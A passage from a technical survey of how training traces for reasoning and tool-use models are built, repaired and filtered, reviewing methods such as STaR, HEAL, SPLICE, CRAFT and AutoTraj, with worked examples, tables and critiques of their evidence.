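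In *Making Complex Reasoning Student-Friendly*, the teacher begins the solution, and the student takes over once its uncertainty is low and it assigns a high enough probability to the teacher's tokens. The student then rewrites the whole solution in its own style. This gives it more control over the wording than replacing fewer than one token in a hundred, but also more opportunity to introduce errors.

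## Repairing failed reasoning traces

Rejection sampling loses the questions for which the teacher wrote no correct trace. To try to recover them, repair gives the teacher information it lacked when it failed, such as the correct answer, a full reference solution, or its own other attempts at the problem.

### Showing the model the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the simplest version. Their model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, learned from its own traces in repeated rounds:

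1. The model attempts every question, usually with a few worked examples in the prompt.
2. A program keeps the traces that end in correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer, and the model writes a new trace. The program keeps the trace if it ends in that answer.
4. The original model trains on both sets of traces. The training examples leave out the hint, as if the model had written every trace unaided.
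5. The newly trained model starts the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. Without it, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, and it stops improving once it no longer solves new questions.

A short formula shows what the hint changes. Let p(r | x) be the probability that the model writes trace r for question x, and p(y | x, r) the probability that it then gives the correct answer y. Rejection sampling draws traces from

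p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

and needs 1/p(y | x) attempts, on average, for each trace it keeps. If the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, that means a thousand attempts. With the answer in the prompt, the model may produce an acceptable trace on the first try. But the hinted prompt only approximates this distribution, and the resulting trace can include steps that the model would almost never take without knowing where it had to end up.

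Hints can recover a large share of failed questions. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a comparison of ways to build training traces, a single attempt per question gave correct traces for 1,466 of 4,000 questions with Qwen3-8B as the student. STaR, which adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, produced accepted traces for another 2,205, or 87% of the failures. However, a trace can be accepted even if it just copies the answer from the prompt.

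Zelikman and colleagues compared training with and without the hinted traces on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and on GSM8K.

| Test | Without hinted traces | With hinted traces | Training questions covered, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.5% | 69.7%, 86.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 10.7% | 25.0%, 28.7% |

The gain from hints on CommonsenseQA is 3.7 points. Hinted traces covered only 8.5% of the training questions in the final round, and the model solved another 78.2% unaided, so much of the benefit may have come from earlier rounds. On GSM8K, the version with hints solved about 8 more of the 1,319 problems, but it also trained for ten more rounds. Hinted traces covered just 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions, because GPT-J usually couldn't reach the right answer to a school arithmetic problem even when the prompt contained it.

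The effect of hints was clearest when the model added long numbers. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to master numbers of one length before it made progress on the next length.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at a higher temperature instead of giving hints. This produced more correct answers but also more faulty reasoning behind them, and the resulting models were worse than those trained without hints. Hinted traces can be faulty too. Some of the model's CommonsenseQA traces just asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and they left open how to filter out bad reasoning when guesses succeed that often.

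### When the answer leaks into the trace

A teacher model that can see the answer may mention it in its reasoning trace, and a student trained on that trace then learns to mention an answer it can't see. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, measured how often this happens. Their teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, read 18,388 case reports with their confirmed diagnoses and wrote a trace for each. They prompted it to save any explicit use of the diagnosis for the end. The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained on these traces with only the case report as input.

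One report describes an 18-year-old with mild facial weakness, tired leg muscles and a slightly raised muscle enzyme. The teacher's trace discusses these signs and then continues, "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The student learned this habit and wrote a similar phrase in 33.9% of 2,000 new cases. The disease it named was wrong in 89.1% of those cases, and it copied the wrong disease into its final diagnosis about three-quarters of the time.

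Singh and colleagues then deleted these phrases from the training traces with a pattern-matching program and trained a second student. They grouped the test cases by what the first student had written:

| First student's trace | Cases | First student | Student trained on cleaned traces | Teacher, without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such phrase | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% | 17.9% |
| Phrase with the correct disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
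| Phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| All cases | 2,000 | 17.2% | 19.6% | 15.5% |

Singh and colleagues report that accuracy fell 18 points, from 20.5% to 2.7%, when the phrase named a wrong disease. This overstates the damage, because the student trained on cleaned traces also did badly on those cases. The 8-point gap between the two students is a better estimate. Cleaning gained 19 correct diagnoses in the first group, lost 20 in the middle one and gained 48 in the last, for a net gain of 47 cases, or 2.4 points (95% interval 0.6 to 4.3).

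Each student comes from a single training run. The task is also a weak test of reasoning, because a keyword search that returned the diagnosis of the most similar training case was right 39% of the time, twice as often as the better student. Although the study shows that cleaning answer-conditioned traces helps, it has no student trained on traces that the teacher wrote without being given the diagnosis, so it can't settle whether a builder should use answer-conditioned traces at all.

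Explicit phrases are easy to find and delete, but it is much harder to detect an argument written to reach a known answer. Such arguments may partly explain why answer-conditioned traces lowered a student's MATH-500 score in the experiment mentioned earlier.

Knowing the answer also doesn't seem to make a model reason better. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models write traces for 125 GSM8K problems with and without the answer in the prompt. Automatic quality scores were lower with the answer for all four models, by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose on a reading-comprehension test, but the metric used there rewards traces that repeat the correct option. Current models solve nearly all GSM8K problems unaided, so this experiment is weak evidence about the hard problems where a builder would want to repair traces.

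### Cutting back to where the teacher became uncertain

STaR discards the failed attempt and starts again. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the beginning of the failed trace and gives the teacher the answer only for the rest. More sampling would not recover every hard problem, since the teacher, Qwen3-32B, still had no correct trace for about 13% of the hard problems on AIME 2025 after 64 attempts at each.

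They built the training data from 919 older AIME problems:

1. The teacher attempts each problem 30 times. The base set holds 5,777 traces with correct answers.
2. If fewer than 15 attempts succeed, the teacher makes 30 more with the answer in the prompt. After filtering, this adds 1,108 traces.
3. If at most one of the original 30 succeeds, a program cuts back ten failed traces, and the teacher writes 20 continuations of each with the answer in the prompt. After filtering, this adds 2,544 traces.

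The program decides where to cut from the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely the teacher spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For step s_t with n_t tokens, the average entropy is

H(s_t) = −(1/n_t) Σ_j Σ_v p_tj(v) log p_tj(v)

where p_tj(v) is the probability of token v at position j of the step. The last step to keep is

t* = argmax [H(s_t) − H(s_t−1)] − 1, for 1 < t < L/3

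where L is the number of steps in the trace. The program looks for the largest jump in entropy in the first third and cuts just before it. Suppose that a trace has 15 steps and the first four have average entropies of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.90. The largest jump is at step 4, so the teacher keeps steps 1 to 3 and continues from there.

Zhang and colleagues search only the first third of a trace for a high-entropy point to cut at, because an early mistake in the plan can ruin everything after it. On 500 hard MATH problems, this range worked better than a narrower or wider one. But entropy measures uncertainty, and the procedure doesn't check that the steps it keeps are correct. If the teacher wrote "7 × 12 = 74" with low entropy and became uncertain only later, the cut would leave the error in place.

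### Detecting shortcuts to a known answer

The second part of HEAL is a filter for traces that jump to the answer. For each step, it calculates a suspicion ratio

R_t = PPL(s_t | q, s_<t) / (NLL(a | q, s_≤t) + ε)

where q is the question and a the correct answer. PPL is the step's perplexity under the teacher without the hint. NLL is the surprisal of the correct answer once the step is in place, and ε = 0.01 prevents division by zero. The ratio is large when a step is unexpected and makes the answer almost certain.

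In the pencil problem, with invented probabilities, the step "7 × 12 = 84" has a perplexity of 1.2 and raises the probability of the answer 25 to 0.6, so its ratio is 1.2/0.52, or 2.3. The step "so 25 pencils must remain", written before any calculation, might have a perplexity of 8 and raise the probability to 0.99, giving a ratio of 8/0.02, or about 400.

The filter ignores the last two steps, where a trace normally states its answer. It scores each trace by its highest remaining peak and removes the 20% with the highest scores. A real insight can also be unexpected and make the answer obvious, so the filter will remove some good traces. It may also penalise careful checking, because once a trace has properly derived its answer, the denominator stays close to 0.01 and an ordinary checking step with a perplexity of 1.2 scores about 60 or more.

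Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 30 traces from each source. It found faulty reasoning or shortcuts in 1 of the base traces, 8 of the repaired traces before filtering, and 3 of the repaired traces after filtering. It also judged 17 of 30 rejected traces faulty, so the filter finds bad traces but also discards many acceptable ones. With samples this small, the drop from 8 to 3 could be chance. If the true rate after filtering is 3 in 30, about 250 faulty traces remained in the repaired set.

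### How much of HEAL's gain comes from repair

The student trains first on the base traces alone, then on the base and hinted traces together, and finally with the repaired traces added. Zhang and colleagues compared this student with others trained on traces from ordinary rejection sampling. One of these baselines used HEAL's sampling budget of 30 attempts for most problems, 60 for hard ones and 260 for the hardest. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with averages over AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA Diamond.

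| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.17 | 40.62 |
| Rejection sampling, 30 attempts | 32.92 | 49.33 |
| Rejection sampling, 128 attempts | 35.63 | 50.77 |
| Rejection sampling, matched budget | 34.17 | 51.12 |
| HEAL without the shortcut filter | 42.08 | 54.15 |
| HEAL without repaired traces | 42.29 | 54.40 |
| HEAL without the three stages | 43.33 | 54.67 |
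| HEAL with random cuts | 50.21 | 56.10 |
| Full HEAL | 53.96 | 58.90 |

The full method averages 58.90%, compared with 51.12% for rejection sampling with a matched budget. With two smaller students, the gains are 6.1 and 2.8 points.

Repair accounts for only part of the gain. Removing any one of the three parts lowers the AIME 2024 score to 42–43% and the average by more than 4 points. Together, these losses exceed the total gain over rejection sampling, so the parts must depend on one another. A student trained without repaired traces still scores 3.3 points higher than the matched-budget student, because of the hinted traces, the filter and the staged training.

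The version without stages gives a better estimate of what the extra data contributes, because it mixes all the data, as ordinary SFT does. It beats rejection sampling by 3.5 points, though the extra data includes hinted traces as well as repaired ones. The version without the shortcut filter does no better than the one without repaired traces. Repair seems to need a filter that checks the reasoning, since every repaired trace already ends in the right answer.

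Half of the 7.8-point average gain comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The student gained 19.8 points there but 5.6 on AIME 2025. Without AIME 2024, the average gain is 4.8 points. The error ranges Zhang and colleagues report cover repeated sampling from one trained student, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

### Following one problem through SPLICE

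A proof can't be checked by its final answer alone, because the proof is itself the answer. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human-written reference solutions in a method called SPLICE. A tutor model compares the teacher model's work with the reference and intervenes when the teacher gets stuck. The teacher is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 models serve as the tutor, and the student is Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

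An example much easier than the olympiad problems they used is to show that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n.

1. The tutor divides the reference solution into substeps. The first factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), the next two show that this product is divisible by 2 and by 3, and the last concludes that it is divisible by 6.
2. The teacher writes a trace and a solution. Suppose that it factors the expression, tries n = 1 to 5, and declares the claim proved.
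3. The tutor checks the written solution five times and accepts it only if all five verdicts agree. It rejects this one.
4. The tutor marks each substep as correct, incorrect or missing, and finds the last paragraph of the trace that did useful work. Here that is the factorisation, so the program deletes the five examples and the false conclusion.
5. The program sets the hint level, which starts at 0. The level falls by one if the teacher has completed more substeps than ever before, and otherwise rises by one, within the range 0 to 4. The teacher has completed its first substep, so the level stays at 0.
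6. The tutor writes a hint about the first substep that isn't yet correct, then rewrites it in the teacher's style. It might read, "I'm not finished yet. Let me check the factorisation. Is this product always even?"
7. The teacher continues from the hint, and the process repeats from step 3.

Suppose that the teacher now proves that the product is even but can't show that it is divisible by 3. Each failed attempt would bring a stronger hint:

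| Level | What the hint gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | Show divisibility by 3 |
| 1 | A specific claim to prove | One of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3 |
| 2 | A method | Look at the remainder when n is divided by 3 |
| 3 | An outline of the remaining argument | Treat the three remainders separately, then combine with evenness |
| 4 | The missing step itself | Remainder 0 makes n a multiple of 3, remainder 1 makes n − 1 one, and remainder 2 makes n + 1 one |

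The finished trace contains the useful beginning, the hints and the continuations, but not the failed passages. This differs from data in which a model makes a mistake and then corrects it. Mahdavi and colleagues don't claim that deleting the failures is better than keeping them, and they cite Chandra and colleagues' finding that traces with wrong answers can still improve a student.

In early runs, the teacher often failed to use a hint. It stopped reasoning at once, or began the next paragraph with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and returned to its old approach. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore blocked such words, and the token that ends the reasoning, for the first 200 tokens after each hint. The rewriting makes a hint resemble the teacher's own text, whereas Kim and colleagues' token replacement fits the text to the student.

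The final check covers only the written solution, so good reasoning that appears only in the trace can't make a poor proof pass. But the tutor also never approves the trace as a whole, so an error in the trace can survive if a later paragraph was useful and the solution was correct.

Mahdavi and colleagues ran this process on 2,500 competition problems, with at most 15 rounds of generation for each. The teacher solved 768 without help and another 1,362 with hints. On the remaining 370, it ignored or contradicted every hint until the rounds ran out.

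### Repaired traces against correct ones

The comparison trains the same student model with the same recipe on each of five sets of traces. AIME accuracy is measured on 90 problems from 2024 to 2026, with eight attempts at each. The proof test has 45 olympiad problems with 32 attempts at each, and model judges graded the attempts from 0 to 7.

| Training set | Traces | AIME | Mean proof score | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more, out of 1,440 |
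|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unedited traces | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct unedited traces | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| Filtered SPLICE traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Filtered, without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

Every SPLICE set includes the traces that the teacher completed without help as well as the repaired ones.

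Training on the filtered SPLICE set instead of all the unedited traces raised AIME accuracy by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and the mean proof score by 0.17 (0.09 to 0.27). The proof score rose on 33 of the 45 problems and fell on the other 12. However, all the proof scores are low, and two-thirds of this student's attempts earned less than one point.

The comparison with the 768 correct traces matters more for deciding whether to repair or discard. The filtered set scored 4.6 points higher than the correct traces on AIME, with an interval that excludes zero. It scored 0.11 higher on proofs, but the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.23, so there may be no true difference. The unfiltered set has a clearer advantage on proofs, at 0.17 (0.09 to 0.27), but its 1.7-point lead on AIME could be chance. No set of repaired traces is clearly better than the correct traces on both main measures.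 All these intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

The proof scores also depend on how often each student finishes. Many attempts ended in endless repetition, so Mahdavi and colleagues cut them off and made the student write up a solution. They did this to 612 attempts by the student trained on correct traces and 620 by the one trained on filtered SPLICE traces. Among attempts that finished normally, the student trained on correct traces scored slightly higher, 1.18 against 1.12. Among those cut off, it scored much lower, 0.84 against 1.18. This was partly due to a formatting fault. In 272 of its attempts, the student trained on correct traces tried to open a tool call instead of ending its reasoning, and then produced nothing. The advantage of repair on proofs could therefore come more from stopping than from better mathematics, although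 the finished attempts may cover different problems for each student.

### What filtering the repaired traces changed

SPLICE records every hint and cut, which helps find defective traces. The first filter removed 121 of the 2,130 traces. In most of those, the tutor had damaged an overlong trace while shortening it. Others had reasoning mixed into the final solution, or a solution to a different problem.

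Removing these 121 traces raised AIME accuracy from 61.5% to 64.4% and the number of near-complete proofs from 25 to 41. The mean proof score fell from 1.21 to 1.15, so the student made less partial progress but finished more of its promising attempts. Among attempts that scored at least 4, the share reaching 6 rose from 19% to 33%. Mahdavi and colleagues had predicted that the best proofs would improve, which makes the result more convincing. Still, the effect is large for removing 6% of the data, the near-complete proofs come from only five or six problems, and just one student was trained on each set.

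The second filter removed another 219 traces in which the teacher received the strongest hints and still made no progress. This hardly changed the scores, but the student finished 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts normally, up from 820. It had apparently learned from traces full of unsuccessful hints to keep going without making progress.

Hints based on a reference solution could also push every student towards the same method. On the proof problems, students trained on the filtered sets tried about 3.4 different approaches per problem, the same as the student trained on unedited traces. The student trained on the unfiltered SPLICE set tried 3.1.

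### The student learns to write its own hints

Hints make up about 4% of the training tokens, but the untrained student gives them such low probability that they account for a fifth to a quarter of its initial loss. After training on the filtered set, the student wrote hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts and 22.2% of its AIME attempts, while students trained without hints wrote none.

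This habit, like the phrase about the ground truth in the medical traces, comes from information that the student doesn't have at test time. But most of the inserted hints are questions, which the student can generate without knowing the answer, whereas the medical phrase states an answer.

Self-hints seem to mark places where the student considers several ways forward. Mahdavi and colleagues counted the tokens where the student's entropy exceeded 2 nats, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely options. Training reduced their frequency from 7.7 to 3.6 per thousand tokens in ordinary text but raised it from 17.3 to 35.0 in the paragraphs after a self-hint.

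Attempts with a self-hint scored 1.48 on average and attempts without one scored 1.00, but this doesn't show that self-hints improve the proofs, because the student used them mostly on problems of medium difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduces the difference to 0.16, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.34. Mahdavi and colleagues have not tested the effect of the hints directly by training with a loss mask on them and checking whether the gains remain.

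### Other explanations for the gain in SPLICE

The tutor, Gemini, is a stronger model than either the teacher or the student, and it works from a human solution. The student trained on correct traces gets neither benefit. Some of the gain may therefore come from information in Gemini and the human solutions, passed on through the hints and the choice of what to keep. Mahdavi and colleagues have not measured how weak the tutor could be. They also couldn't compare SPLICE with training directly on the tutor's reasoning, because Google doesn't expose Gemini's full traces.

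The filtered SPLICE set has 2.6 times as many traces as the correct-only set of 768 and covers 2.6 times as many problems, including harder ones. These differences could explain much of its advantage over the correct-only set, but not its advantage over the full unedited set, which has even more traces and covers more problems. Training on 768 randomly chosen SPLICE traces would control for size, but Mahdavi and colleagues report no such experiment.

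The correct-only set in SPLICE counts only one attempt per problem, so more attempts might enlarge it. SPLICE argues that the set can't grow because it already contains every problem the teacher solves unaided, but also acknowledges that a failed attempt doesn't mean the teacher could never solve the problem. SPLICE allowed up to 15 rounds of generation per problem, so a fair comparison would give rejection sampling a similar number of attempts. HEAL included such a comparison, and the extra attempts added only 1.8 points to ordinary rejection sampling. More attempts might therefore narrow the gap in SPLICE without closing it.

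The choice of judges may also have inflated the proof scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the solutions for the training set and was also one of the three judges, alongside a newer Gemini model and an NVIDIA model. A student trained on proofs that Gemini approved may learn to write in a way that Gemini grades generously. But the combined grades agreed well with human grades on 90 proofs (a correlation of 0.80), and the AIME scores don't depend on judges.

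The result may also depend on the student. Kaur and colleagues (2026), cited by Mahdavi and colleagues, found that reasoning models lost up to 17% of their accuracy on competition problems after training on traces from a teacher that could see the solution, while ordinary instruction-tuned models improved. Local hints may avoid this loss, but the student in SPLICE is instruction-tuned, and nobody has tested the method on a student that already reasons at length.

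### Merging the steps that several traces share

Unlike HEAL and SPLICE, Ling and colleagues' method, CRAFT, doesn't need a correct answer or solution. It relies on the assumption that correct steps recur across a model's attempts at the same problem, while mistakes tend to differ.

The model writes five traces. A program removes the steps that share unusually little vocabulary with the rest. The model then turns each trace into a graph, with steps as points and an edge wherever one step depends on another. Each edge gets a weight between 0 and 1, based mostly on the model's confidence in the dependency and partly on the words the two steps share. The program adds up each edge's weights over the traces that contain it, divides by five, and removes edges whose result is below 0.3. Finally, the model writes a new trace by following the remaining steps in order.

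In the pencil problem, suppose three traces reach the subtraction from "7 × 12 = 84" and one reaches it from "7 × 12 = 74". If every edge has a weight of 0.7, the method keeps the correct edge, which scores 3 × 0.7/5 = 0.42, and removes the wrong one, which scores 0.14. An edge that appears in only one trace cannot score above 0.2, so the method also removes any correct step that appears in only one trace.

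With GPT-5.4-nano, the merged traces gave the right answer on 63.2% of OlympiadBench problems, compared with 57.6% for a majority vote over ten traces and 44.1% for a single trace. CRAFT was the most accurate in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but its lead over the best alternative was statistically significant in only five.

Most of the method's improvement over an ordinary trace seems to come from reorganising the solution and writing it out again step by step, rather than from consensus among traces. In a separate comparison on the same OlympiadBench problems, the method scored 60.6% with five traces and 58.1% with one, where consensus is impossible.

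Ling and colleagues did not train a student on the merged traces, so the traces' value as training data is unknown. The traces avoid answer leakage because the model never sees the answer, and they score better than ordinary traces on automatic measures of quality. But they contain only seven or eight steps, and Guha and colleagues found that removing long traces made students much worse. Like a majority vote, merging also fails when most attempts make the same mistake, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge.

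## Filtering and repairing tool-use trajectories

The repairs described so far apply to traces written entirely by models or people. Tool-use trajectories also contain the tools' replies, and rewriting those by hand may create a record of something that never happened.

### What tools change

Suppose the teacher in the pencil problem sends 84 − 95 to a calculator instead of 84 − 59, and gets −11. The builder has to correct the call, run it and insert the new reply, because correcting the call alone would leave −11 in the trajectory. The teacher then has to redo every later step that depended on −11.

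Replacing a wrong call and running the correct one takes an instant with a calculator, but many tools change something when they run. If a wrong call cancelled a customer's order, the dataset builder has to restore the shop's database to its earlier state before trying the right call.

The thoughts a model writes between tool calls are easier to edit. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for visual puzzles such as reading subway maps. To vary the style of the training data, they had a second model rewrite the thoughts but leave the calls, results and answers unchanged, so no tool had to run again. This works as long as each new thought still justifies the call that follows it.

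Trajectories are also long, so rejection sampling can discard many good steps because of one bad one. If a task takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure spoils the result, only 36% of attempts succeed and rejection sampling discards the rest.

The tools can fail too. In *VideoResearchAgent* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent's live video searches worked 73% of the time and took 13 seconds on average, and opening a new video worked 80% of the time and took 41 seconds. At those rates, an attempt with four searches and four new videos has a 12% chance of avoiding tool failures.

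### Generating and checking trajectories

Text-based research agents such as DR Tulu find their evidence on web pages, but the agent that Zhou and colleagues trained has to find a video, go to the right moment and examine what is on screen. One of their questions describes the James Webb Space Telescope without naming it, then asks how many solar-panel sections of an older telescope, often compared with it, are visible in a particular shot of a 30th-anniversary film. The agent has to identify the older telescope as Hubble, find the film and count the sections. The answer is four, in a frame at 2 minutes 27 seconds.

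They built the training data in four steps:

1. A program collects chains of related videos, and a model writes questions about details visible in their frames.
2. Two other systems try each question, one with no tools and one with text search only. If either succeeds, the question goes, because it doesn't require watching anything. This leaves 3,534 questions.
3. The teacher, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, receives only the question and works with the live tools. The trajectory records its decisions, calls, results, frames and answer.
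4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges each trajectory and keeps 2,301 of them, or 65%.

The judge looks for malformed calls, repeated queries, loops and answers that the tool results don't support. It also rejects trajectories that are too simple to teach anything, such as one search followed by an answer. It is instructed to discard a trajectory when in doubt.

Unlike most filters, this one gives little weight to whether the answer is right. The prompt describes the reference answers as unreliable and lets the judge use them only as a weak hint. The judge also receives a placeholder instead of each frame. If the teacher found the right moment but counted three panels instead of four, the trajectory could still pass. Such errors may be common, because the same teacher answered only 52% of the questions correctly on Video-BrowseComp, the benchmark for this kind of research.

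Training on the 2,301 trajectories raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student on that benchmark from 30.0% to 36.7%, or 14 more questions out of 210. The student made half as many tool calls as before but almost as many distinct ones (17.2 per question, down from 17.9), so most of the calls it dropped were repeats. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a student on all 3,534 trajectories, so the judge's contribution to this gain is unknown.

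### Errors inside successful trajectories

Tool-use trajectories have their own kind of flawed positive. *GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that analyse satellite data after floods, fires and other disasters. An orchestrator model divides each task among three specialist models. It issues a contract with every subtask, specifying the goal, context, output type, required evidence, output format and completion conditions.

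The contract makes errors checkable at each step. If F_t is the set of actions that satisfy the contract at step t, and a_t is the action the specialist takes, then

v_t = 1 if a_t is not in F_t, and 0 otherwise

A violation (v_t = 1) can be a malformed argument, missing evidence, the wrong output format or stopping too early.

Suppose the orchestrator asks for a safe evacuation route and requires the flood map as evidence. The specialist returns the fastest route without opening the map, and the route happens to be dry. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps the trajectory because the answer is correct, and a student model trained on it learns to skip the map. In other trajectories, a later step makes up for violating a requirement.

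Hasan and colleagues correct individual actions. They look through trial trajectories for the most frequent failures, such as invalid calls, repeated actions and references to files that don't exist. They then replace each wrong action with one that is valid in the same state and under the same contract, and check the replacement against the task's rules and reference files. Each training example contains only a state, a contract and a corrected action, so nobody has to regenerate the rest of the trajectory.

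After training on this data, the agents satisfied 88% of their contracts, up from 18%, and the accuracy of their answers rose from 23% to 82%. Much of this gain must come from simply learning the tools and formats, since the untrained agents hardly ever used the expected sequence of tools. The comparison doesn't include agents trained on uncorrected successful trajectories, so it doesn't show how much the corrections added.

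Other recent recipes also work on individual decisions. For *Motif 3* (2026), a preliminary model finds the decisions in unsuccessful trajectories that are most likely to cause failure. The developers then generate similar cases with corrected actions and mix these with complete trajectories. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) argues that builders should require a trajectory to succeed, but still check each decision before training on it.

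### Rewriting weak trajectories from scratch

Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, replace the whole trajectory. Their method, AutoTraj, starts from 10,000 questions that a model can answer with the help of web search or Python code. A model trained for tool use makes two attempts at each, with at most three tool calls per attempt. Trajectories with wrong answers count as low quality. The rest get a score:

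S = 0.4 S_conf + 0.3 S_len + 0.3 S_rep

- S_conf is 0 if the trajectory contains a word of doubt, such as "maybe", "perhaps", "seems" or "recheck", and 1 if it contains none.
- S_len is exp(−(len − l)² / 2σ²), where l is the length of the shortest correct trajectory for the question and σ sets how fast the score falls with extra length.
- S_rep is 1 minus the proportion of word sequences that repeat.

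A trajectory needs a score above 0.86 to count as high quality. If both attempts at a question pass, only the better one counts, unless both score above 0.9.

A trajectory with no words of doubt, a length score of 0.8 and 10% repetition scores 0.4 + 0.24 + 0.27 = 0.91 and passes. Adding one "perhaps" lowers the score to 0.51. No trajectory with a word of doubt can pass, because the other two terms add up to at most 0.6. When only one attempt at a question is correct, it sets its own length standard and gets a length score of 1. The quality score then mostly checks for words of doubt, because a trajectory without them fails only if more than 47% of its word sequences repeat.

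There is some reason to penalise hesitation, since student models did better in mathematics when trained without the DeepSeek-R1 traces that changed approach most often. But that filter removed only the most extreme tenth of traces, and a research agent also has good reasons to express doubt. The rule rejects any trajectory that contains "This page seems to describe a different person", even though that is a useful observation.

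To repair a low-quality trajectory, Gong and colleagues give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the question and the trajectory, but not the correct answer. If the trajectory's answer is wrong, they tell the model so and instruct it to find the cause silently. If the answer is right, they instruct it to look for redundant steps, unclear logic and vague words. In both cases the model writes a new trajectory from scratch, with its own tool calls and no words of doubt. They accept the new trajectory if it passes the same evaluation as the originals.

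| Original trajectory | Number | Accepted repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, high quality | 5,938 | Not needed |
| Correct answer, low quality | 2,475 | 1,491 (60%) |
| Wrong answer | 11,587 | 5,687 (49%) |

The final SFT set has 13,116 trajectories, and 55% of them are repairs. Writing repairs from scratch avoids leaving an outdated result after an edited call, but it also makes a repair hard to distinguish from an ordinary attempt by a larger model. The 32-billion-parameter model might have solved many of the same questions without seeing the failed trajectory, and Gong and colleagues don't report a control that tests this.

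The ablation compares versions of the method on four tests, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student model. 2Wiki questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very hard expert questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | 2Wiki | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with repaired trajectories ("w/o RL") | 3.33 | 77.63 | 28.00 | 6.40 | 28.84 |
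| SFT without repaired trajectories ("w/o RT") | 6.67 | 75.82 | 26.50 | 6.10 | 28.77 |
| SFT and RL, no trajectory reward ("w/o TR") | 3.33 | 78.85 | 28.50 | 5.20 | 28.97 |
| Full AutoTraj | 23.33 | 79.98 | 29.50 | 7.00 | 34.95 |

Removing the repaired trajectories changed the student's average score by 0.07 points, though Gong and colleagues describe the effect as "a significant performance drop". The student trained with repairs solved 24 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and one fewer of the 30 AIME problems. Without AIME, its average is 1.2 points higher, a small gain given that it trained on more than twice as many examples.

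The labels are also inconsistent. The text says that the version without repaired trajectories ("w/o RT") is equivalent to the "vanilla" baseline, which combines SFT with ordinary RL. But that baseline's scores are identical to those in the "w/o TR" row, and an appendix says it trained on AutoTraj's own data, which would fit "w/o TR" but not "w/o RT". It is therefore unclear whether the student without repaired trajectories also went through RL. If it did, the comparison changes two things at once and can't isolate the value of repair.

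The full method's 6-point lead over "w/o TR" comes from a reward model trained to distinguish flawed trajectories from their repairs. Solving six more AIME problems accounts for 5 of those points. The repairs may be useful for training a reward model, but this ablation gives almost no evidence that they improve SFT.

Such a repair can keep the student from seeing the model recover from a mistake. In one published example, the model originally ran faulty code, realised the error and corrected the code. In the repaired trajectory, it runs correct code the first time.

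### Masking the wrong steps

Masking the loss on mistaken steps lets a model learn how an agent recovers from a mistake without learning to make it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) applies such a mask to agents that fix software bugs. The data comes from about 25,000 trajectories, 61% of which ended in a patch that failed the project's tests. The paper uses 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from this set.

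A critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labels every step of a failed trajectory as good, unnecessary or harmful. It isn't given the trajectory's outcome. The loss mask gives every token of a harmful step a weight of 0 and the agent's other tokens a weight of 1.

Suppose a shop's program miscounts its pencils because two functions assume 10 pencils to a box instead of 12. The teacher fixes one function, after a false start, and overlooks the other. With invented losses, the trajectory looks like this:

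| Step | Label | Weight | Loss without mask | Loss with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the counting function | Good | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Open the file | Good | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Change "boxes × 10" to "boxes + 12" | Harmful | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Run a test, which fails | Good | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Change "boxes + 12" to "boxes × 12" | Good | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Submit with the other function still wrong | Harmful | 0 | 1 | 0 |
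| Total | | | 23 | 13 |

The project's tests fail, so rejection sampling would discard all six steps. Without a mask, the largest part of the loss would train the student to write "boxes + 12". With the mask, the student learns to run a test after an edit and to correct a wrong edit when the test fails.

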